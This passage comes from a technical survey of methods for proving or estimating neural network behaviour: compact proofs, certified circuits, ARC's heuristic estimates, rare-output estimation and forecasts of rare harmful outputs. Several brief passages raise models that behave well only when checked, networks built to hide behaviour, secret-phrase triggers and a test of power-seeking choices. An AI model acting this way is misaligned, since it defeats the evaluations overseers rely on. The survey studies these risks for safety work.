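To save more time, C can find the worst case of each part of the calculation separately. This may combine worst cases that cannot occur together. For example, suppose one part contributes k and another contributes −k, with k between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −10, gives −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums. This raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

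C can also simplify the table of attention scores by calculating with the largest piece of the table's singular value decomposition and putting a bound on the effect of the rest. The largest piece has a scale factor of about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next.

The table shows the average results for the 151 networks with K = 4.

| What C does | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
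| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also groups numbers far below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies the attention table | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also avoids multiplying out the remaining attention terms | 2 million | 31.6% |

The last two steps save almost nothing at this size. They would help only in larger networks, and even there C would require multiplying out the whole copy table, which Gross and colleagues found no way to avoid.

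Across all 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs gave looser limits. Among proofs of the same type, networks that fitted the explanation more closely had tighter limits, but the relationship was only moderate. In the strategy where it was clearest, fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the limits.

The computation saved grows quickly with K. With K = 20 there are about 10³⁶ inputs, and running the network on all of them would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average limit of 88.4%.

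An ordinary test still gives a better lower bound on average accuracy. With K = 4, testing 10,000 random inputs would typically support a bound of about 98.7% at 95% confidence. But the proof guarantees the right answer for every input in a case that passes, even if an attacker chooses the input. The cubic proof leaves about 787,000 inputs uncovered, and an attacker would search these for the roughly 13,000 that the average network gets wrong.

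### Structureless noise

The fall from 67.5% to 31.6% in the last row of the table comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention table is the product of four matrices. After they removed the main directions from each matrix, the remainders looked random. C needs a limit on how much these remainders can change the difference between two numbers' attention scores.

In one network, the true maximum of the noise is 1.85, while one step in a number's size changes the score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is nearly harmless. But confirming this directly requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the computation that C is supposed to avoid. The table compares the limits from different methods.

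| Method | Limit on the noise |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some matrices and bound the remaining product row by row | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the largest stretch factor of each matrix | 43 |
| Apply the row-by-row bound at every multiplication | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall size (Frobenius norm) of each matrix | 2,732 |

A limit of 97 is as large as the effect of increasing a number by 14, so C can no longer rely on attention to separate numbers that are closer than that. A limit of 2,732 is as large as the effect of an increase of almost 400, which makes the proof worthless because no two numbers differ by more than 63.

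The limits are loose because the remainders point in unrelated directions and hardly reinforce one another. C has no short argument for this, so it has to allow for the worst direction of each matrix lining up exactly with that of the next. The largest stretch factor of the multiplied-out noise is 7.6, but the product of the four matrices' separate factors is about 30. The limit is therefore four times too high after three multiplications, or about 1.6 times per multiplication. At the same rate, 100 multiplications in a deep network would make the limit about 10²⁰ times too high.

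A better explanation of the algorithm might not solve this problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the noise's typical effect, which would mean no longer requiring a proof.

### Modular addition and group operations

Networks with a layer of ordinary non-linear units are harder to explain than a single attention head. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) addresses this problem for arithmetic that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. It explains the non-linear layer as numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up a limited number of values.

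An idealised version shows how this can work. Turn the two inputs into angles A and B on the clock face, and a candidate answer into an angle C. A hidden unit with phase φ computes max(0, cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ)), and the network multiplies the result by cos(C + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the units approximates the integral

∫ max(0, cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ)) cos(C + 2φ) dφ = (4/3) × |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

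For given inputs, the right-hand side is largest when C equals A + B, the correct answer, unless the inputs are exactly opposite each other, in which case it is zero for every C. With this formula, a verifier would need to bound the difference between the trained units' sum and the integral, instead of evaluating every unit on every pair of inputs.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to a broader family of tasks. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined, such as the ways of shuffling four cards. The network receives two operations and has to name the result of doing one after the other. The paper uses an explanation of the trained network to build an idealised network. The proof calculates the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the others, and a limit on how far the real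 network's scores can be from the idealised ones. The real network is proved correct on an input when the margin exceeds the limit. Because the idealised network is highly symmetrical, a single run is enough to check its accuracy.

This gave non-vacuous limits for most of the trained networks. For one network, the proved accuracy was 100%, while a proof based on an older explanation of it gave 0%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation. A tighter limit is evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a shorter proof is evidence that it is simple. The paper lists work by Jaburi and colleagues from the same year as a further application.

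A high grade is hard to fake because the limit is proved, but a low grade may reflect a poor explanation, structureless noise or a clumsy proof. For example, moving an average from one part of the calculation to another doubled the limit for the largest-number task, even though both versions left the same amount of the network unexplained, according to Gross and colleagues' measure.

None of these results comes close to covering a language model in use. Vocabulary size is a lesser obstacle. With 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, the cubic proof would take about 10²⁰ operations, far fewer than it took to train GPT-3. But that estimate applies to a single attention head with a suitable mechanism, and nobody has a faithful explanation of a whole language model. The noise would also pass through dozens of layers. Even if both problems were solved, a proof would need a definition of the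 right answer for every input, and if it averaged over all token sequences, almost all of them would be gibberish. The existing proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. Gross and colleagues expect that established methods can account for the rounding, but they have not done this.

### Circuits with certificates

Many explanations cover only one behaviour and part of a network. A circuit, for example, is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. They usually test this claim by patching, which means replacing the activations of all the other components with fixed values, such as zero or an average. They then check on sample inputs whether the output stays close to the original.

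The agreement may fail on inputs just outside the sample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore used neural network verifiers, which can prove a property for every input in a continuous region. Their method can certify three things about a circuit:

- **Agreement over an input region.** With the other components held at fixed values, the circuit's output is within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input within a distance ε of the chosen ones.
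- **Robustness to patching.** On the chosen inputs, the circuit's output stays within δ whichever activations the other components take, provided that some input in a stated region produces them.
- **Minimality.** The circuit has no unnecessary components, in one of several senses.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. In the check for agreement over a region, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier looks for the largest difference between their outputs. In the check for patching, the halves receive different inputs, and the full network's activations fill in for the components missing from the circuit.

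This bounds the worst-case gap between a network and a simpler circuit that stands in for it, which is the step that was missing from surrogate-based proofs. The bound holds only near the chosen inputs. The verifier also has to process the full network along with the circuit, and if it can do that, it can often check a safety property on the full network directly. The circuit is therefore more useful for understanding the network than for reducing the computation a proof requires.

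A small example shows why minimality has several senses. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the XOR of six units. Unit 1 computes x₂, units 2 and 3 both compute x₁, units 4 and 5 both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and unit 6 is always zero. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. In the table, n is the number of components in the full network.

| Type of minimality | What it guarantees | Example | Checks needed |
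|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one known component breaks the circuit | Units 1 to 5 | About log n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Units 1, 2 and 3 | Up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of components breaks it | Units 2 and 4 | About n, under a condition given below |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Unit 1 | Possibly exponential in n |

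The basic algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing components one at a time. If the verifier can still prove agreement, the component stays removed. In the XOR example, the algorithm removes only unit 6 and keeps units 1 to 5, because removing any one of those changes the output, although removing units 2 and 3 together would not.

Such dead ends cannot occur if adding components never breaks agreement, a condition called monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds when they certify both kinds of robustness together, under two assumptions. The patching region must include the input region, and some input must produce each mixture of activations from different inputs. Many networks will violate the second assumption. For example, a network violates it if two units always carry the same value as each other, because no input produces a mixture in which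 they differ.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to find the smallest valid circuit. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks agreement, every valid circuit must keep at least one member of that group. If all such groups are known, the smallest set with a member of each is the smallest valid circuit. For example, if the groups are {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, the smallest valid circuit is {b, d}. Hadad and colleagues searched only for groups of up to three components, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some circuits from the basic algorithm matched that limit, so they were as small as possible.

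They tested the method on small image networks, most of them from an annual verification competition. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other data sets. The table compares certified circuits with circuits that had passed only a test on sample inputs. For both kinds, the components outside the circuit were held at zero. The third column shows how many of the circuits tested only on samples stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

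| Data set | Components, ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Components, certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| German traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

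All the certified circuits were robust, but that follows from how the algorithm works, so the comparison with ordinary circuits is more informative. In the patching experiments, only 33 to 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values were robust. The certified circuits were about the same size, so preventing these failures took few extra components. Certification took up to 90 minutes, while the ordinary methods took less than a second.

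These certificates apply to small regions around particular images, in networks where circuits have at most a few dozen components. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, though they expect the method to extend to more models as verifiers improve. Text is also difficult because a small region around one word's vector may not contain any other word. For language models, researchers still rely on methods without such certificates. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, focuses on reducing the computation needed to search for circuits, which in its method grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined.

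### How hard it is to find a circuit

Faster computers and better software may not be enough to make searching for circuits practical. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this search are intractable in general for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of fully connected layers.

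Adolfi and colleagues study the problem of finding a circuit, with at most a given number of neurons, that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but a network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible circuits of ten neurons. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient method can solve every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. An efficient method also cannot guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

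Requiring a circuit to agree with the network on every input makes the problem even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out any disagreement. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this partly explains why simplified models can match a network on test data but fail elsewhere. They prove that no efficient method can always avoid such failures, but this does not establish what caused the failures researchers have observed.

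Some easier problems can be solved efficiently, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input. If neurons are removed one by one in any order, some single removal must break the behaviour, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a removal in about 20 runs for a million neurons. The neurons left just before it form a circuit that works and has one component known to be essential, though it may also contain many useless ones. A computer can also efficiently find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. For a chosen group of 20 neurons, it can check whether a behaviour survives every possible removal by trying all of the roughly one million combinations.

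The theorems rule out an efficient method that always finds the smallest faithful circuit in a multilayer perceptron. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the theorems also matter for neuron-level searches in language models. But they are about the worst case, which includes networks built to encode hard puzzles. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The single-input version of the problem can also be translated into SAT, a standard logic problem for which existing programs often work well in practice.

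The theorems don't conflict with certified circuits either, because each of the verifier's checks can take exponential time in the worst case, and Hadad and colleagues guarantee the smallest circuit only when their search for groups of essential components goes far enough.

A compact proof avoids part of the difficulty, because the explanation can come from any source, including guesswork, and C only has to check what follows from it. But checking agreement on every input is hard in general, and some networks may perform perfectly even though no short proof of this exists.

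## Estimating behaviour from the weights without a proof

Even without a short proof, a developer may be able to calculate a good estimate of how a network behaves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, this is difficult because a proof has to allow for every way in which a network's parts might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. The structureless noise in the largest-number network is an example.

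ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which treats unexplained terms as patternless until someone points out a pattern. Mathematicians already reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its decimal digits are zeros, but 1/10 is the best guess unless someone finds a reason for some digits to be more common than others. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of the largest-number network that was similar to the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved limits were.

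The underlying rule, called the presumption of independence, is to treat two quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they are not. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to turn this rule into a general procedure, which they call a heuristic estimator. They left open whether any such procedure can accept the sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

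### Carrying means and covariances through a network

A small network shows how such an estimate works. Draw two inputs, x₁ and x₂, independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Two hidden units receive

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

Each unit outputs h = max(0, z), and the network's output is y = h₁ + h₂. We want to know how often y exceeds 3, without running the network.

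Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is 0.6, because both depend on x₁. Replacing negative values with zero raises each unit's mean to 0.399 and lowers its variance to 0.341. For the new covariance, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give a series that holds for normally distributed inputs. With an incoming covariance of c, it begins

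Cov(h₁, h₂) = 0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

At c = 0.6 this comes to 0.180. So y has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.180, or about 1.04. If y were normally distributed, it would exceed 3 about 1.5% of the time.

| What the estimate takes into account | Chance that y exceeds 3 |
|---|---|
| Means and variances, with the two units presumed independent | 0.4% |
| Also their covariance | 1.5% |
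| Also the skewness of y | 5.2% |
| True value | 4.7% |

The estimate in the top row does not account for both units using x₁. Accounting for this in the second row raises the estimate almost fourfold. The third row uses a standard correction because y is never negative and has a long upper tail. The first two estimates are far too low, but nothing in their calculation shows this.

Means, covariances and skewness are the first in a series of statistics called cumulants. Cumulants of third order and higher are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to a chosen order. It works best in wide networks, where each unit adds up many inputs and the sums are closer to normal than in this example.

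### Surprise accounting

ARC grades explanations by counting bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts everything in the explanation that happened to work out for no apparent reason, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight binary inputs that looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs.

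| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each "true" carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. An OR gate gives "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing about the final gate reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to describe and reduces the total surprise by only slightly more than that. Together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, however, it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Joining a statement to its negation with OR always gives "true", so the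 outputs are no longer surprising.

This last explanation is also a proof, but an explanation doesn't have to be one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, whose output has no recognisable relation to its input, the best available explanation would probably be to treat the output as random.

The sum resembles a description length, which also adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to correct its errors. ARC compares it to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that adds (d/2) ln n to a measure of how badly a model with d parameters fits n examples. Watanabe's free-energy formula reduces to the same expression for regular models. But a compression bound counts the bits needed to describe the network, whereas surprise accounting takes the network as given and counts the bits needed to explain why it behaves as it does. The compression bound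 also gives a proved limit on error, while a low surprise total shows only that an explanation is short and leaves little unexplained.

The total suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC compares it with the number of bits of optimisation, which measures how much selection went into choosing the parameters. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls this a full understanding. By the same standard, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

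### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several ways of estimating the probability of rare behaviour in transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as strings of random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens and estimated the probability that the model would rank each one first as the next token.

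All the targets had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had a budget equivalent to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero. To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many runs, so the estimates for the rarest targets are rough.

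Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution, q, under which the target is more common, and correct for this by counting each success as p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. If q makes an input 1,000 times more likely, a success on that input counts as a thousandth. ITGIS uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score, and makes those tokens more likely at each position separately. MHIS takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

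The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which does not require finding any input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates how often the target would score highest. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each sample's final activations into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two are uncorrelated. It then assumes they are independent, so the first part of any sample can be combined with the remainder of any other. From 65,536 samples this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share that produce the target.

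Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving the same well-chosen estimate for every target, which Wu and Hilton used as a stand-in for plain sampling. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton still see a case for activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a hash function with 256-bit outputs. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives that output a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a behaviour. This amounts to adversarial training on the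 inputs found if they use importance sampling, but extrapolation could make a behaviour less likely even when no search had found an input that triggers it.

The ranking of the methods depends partly on how they are scored. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not have those probabilities. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise an underestimate than an overestimate.

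They also found that QLD tends to overestimate rare events, which they attribute to treating uncorrelated quantities as independent. For example, a number drawn from the standard normal distribution is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely. At each stage, their own method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and generates plausible variations of them. If it keeps half the activations at each of 20 stages, the estimate is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Plausibility depends on a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so a poor fit would bias the estimate.

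When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is safer when estimating risk, but a method that tended to overestimate on a few small models may still underestimate on another model.

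All these experiments concern a single output token, which a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about usually involves long outputs or a series of actions.

### Matching random sampling at equal cost

In 2025 ARC settled on a more measurable goal. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that for any network design, some method can use a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of compute. The method may use a short explanation of the network as advice. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle, and expects that a method that is never less accurate than sampling will be much more accurate on networks with a lot of structure.

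For example, suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing a catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸.

The estimate has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose that, based on a network's known structure, we estimate its average output to be 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs we test. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimate rises only to 100/2ⁿ, whereas a tester would conclude that the output is nearly always 1. ARC rejects the tester's conclusion, though it is usually sensible, because training could have produced a model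 that behaves well only when someone is checking.

ARC began with problems simpler than a trained network. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimates that are competitive with sampling on several of them, such as counting the solutions of random logic formulas. Wu and colleagues then applied cumulant propagation to multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough error, this takes less compute than sampling by a factor of the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used the usual max(0, z).

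ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, reports on tiny recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Network | Weights | Estimate compared with sampling at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256, 2 hidden layers | Random | About 1,000 times better |
| Width 256, 4 hidden layers | Random | About 10 to 100 times better |
| Width 256, 8 hidden layers | Random | Worse when the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |
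| 10 parameters, 2 numbers | Trained | Much better |
| 32 parameters, 3 numbers | Trained | About equal |
| 432 parameters, 10 numbers | Trained | No competitive estimate |

The advantage over sampling on random networks is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in a four-layer network exceeds 3, the same question as in the small example above. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, their method's typical error was under 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,700 samples. That many samples would nearly always give an estimate of zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, most of which the current program spends on minor steps.

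For the 10-parameter network, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, 22 of which account for two pairs of coefficients that agree to within about 1 part in 2,000. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, so it counts the network as fully understood. The method goes one by one through the regions where the network is linear, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

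ARC's researchers worked out approximately what five of the 16 hidden neurons in the 432-parameter network compute, such as the largest number seen so far. They used the idea to build a better network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But understanding these features was not enough for them to produce a competitive estimate of the trained network's own accuracy, which is 95.3%. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described matching sampling on such models as surprisingly difficult.

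ARC plans to perfect its methods on random networks and then adapt them to each step of training. It acknowledges that it has not finished even the first part, because its methods break down as networks get deeper. In 2026 it launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on random networks, starting with networks of eight hidden layers.

### When an estimate deserves trust

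Critics of heuristic estimates can point out that, in the example with three conditions, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million if all three hold on exactly the same inputs, which is a trillion times the estimate. A poor proof gives a visibly loose limit, but a poor estimate looks the same as a good one. Someone could also hide a behaviour by building a network whose apparently unrelated parts act together on a few inputs.

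One ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, accepts that an estimate that assumes independence can be badly wrong. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

ARC proposes observing training and recording each structure as it forms. ARC expects that this need not take longer than the training itself, which would roughly double the total computation. The method would help a company that trains its own model, but not someone who has only the finished weights. The estimator also has no way to check that the recorded explanation is true. ARC argues that such a check is unnecessary because a successful method would be guaranteed to be accurate on average over the randomness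 in training. The estimate for a particular model could still be bad.

The defence also relies on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. This is the conjecture that if a network's behaviour is very unlikely according to simple estimates, there must be a structural reason for it, which an explanation can include. The same researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of this kind, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

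The argument against relying on proofs is also strong, but it doesn't make the estimates reliable. For now, a high estimate of a dangerous behaviour is a good reason to investigate, but a low one is only weak evidence of safety.

A single estimate may be right by luck, so better evidence would have to come from many networks. ARC suggests adding noise to a network's weights and averaging the estimator's squared error over the noisy versions, or retraining from different random seeds, which is better but takes more compute. Suppose an estimator is right to within a factor of two on all of 300 networks from the same training process. By the 3/n rule, we could then be 95% confident that it would miss by more than that on at most 1% of further networks from that process. The estimator has to be final before anyone compares it with the true values, and the events must be common enough to count.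 Applying the estimator to rarer events or larger models would still be an extrapolation.

The errors should also follow no pattern. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimates are always too low when two units share an input, it could have used the shared input to correct them.

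Success on ordinary networks would not show that the method withstands deliberate deception. Testing that would require people who know the method to build networks designed to make it underestimate how often a behaviour occurs. The networks would have to be small enough to measure the true rate by brute force.

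## Rare failures, changed inputs and hidden triggers

An average-case bound can be correct and still leave a system unsafe to use. The failures it permits may add up over billions of uses, the inputs may change after testing, or an attacker may know one input that makes the system fail.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

By the 3/n rule, 10,000 tests without a failure support a limit of 3 failures in 10,000 uses. Popular language models answer billions of queries a day, and at one billion this limit allows 300,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to three failures a day would take a billion tests without a failure. Parulekar and Liu point out that at this scale, improbable events can become certain to happen eventually. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures a day.

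Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test. A language model's answers are random, so a query that got a safe answer in the test may get a harmful one next time. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Developers can estimate this probability by sending the query many times. If the behaviour is producing one specific harmful sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token in that sentence. Either way, they learn something about the risk even if every answer in the test was safe.

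Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Among n queries in use, the most dangerous one will have an elicitation probability of roughly Q(n). The forecast assumes that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues find the constants C and k by fitting a line, on suitable logarithmic scales, to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three distributions, and this formula corresponds to the Gumbel distribution.

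For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n, to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. Drawing one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have shown no failure.

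In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues calculated how likely several Claude models were to reply with one particular harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for much larger sets. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the queries in the test instead of concentrating on the highest ten.

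| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the extreme-value method was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the worst-query forecasts, it was that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

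The last row of the table matters because the total risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. A million queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer will produce about ten harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user is trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions that included a bad option, such as seeking power. When no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. This was a small improvement on the simpler method, which was off by 18 points.

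These forecasts extend over at most three powers of ten, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion covers six. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But when they used forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they forecast further ahead. The method also depends on the ten highest values following the same pattern as the worst cases in use. If a behaviour needs a secret phrase, its probability may be near zero on every test query, and the ten values would then contain no sign of it.

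Later work leaves these questions mostly open. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) starts from the share F of queries whose elicitation probability is at or below some threshold. The chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 queries if F is 99.9%. The paper used 30% of its 7,725 queries for evaluation and the rest to simulate deployment, so the simulated deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The queries also consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, and paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

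*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model instead, so that a fixed extreme-value method forecasts its highest risk scores more accurately. This could make the forecasts more useful, but the risk itself can still be high.

### A bound for changed inputs

Forecasts and test-set bounds both assume that the inputs in use come from the tested distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for inputs that come from a different one. They call the original distribution, with its correct labels, the source and the new one the target. For every model in a class H,

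target error ≤ source error + ½Δ + J

The divergence Δ measures how much the source and target distributions differ, based on how often models in H disagree with each other. Each pair of models has a disagreement rate on source inputs and another on target inputs, and Δ is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs. The best joint error J is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H can achieve.

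Suppose a message filter has a 2% error rate on the messages it was built for. If Δ is 0.30 and J is 1%, its error rate on messages from a new group of users is at most 2 + 15 + 1 = 18%. The true rate may be much lower, but the bound cannot establish this.

The proof compares the filter with the model h* that achieves J. The filter can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of Δ, they disagree at most ½Δ more often on the target than on the source. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. The filter's target error is therefore at most its source error plus ½Δ plus J, where J is the sum of h*'s errors on the two distributions.

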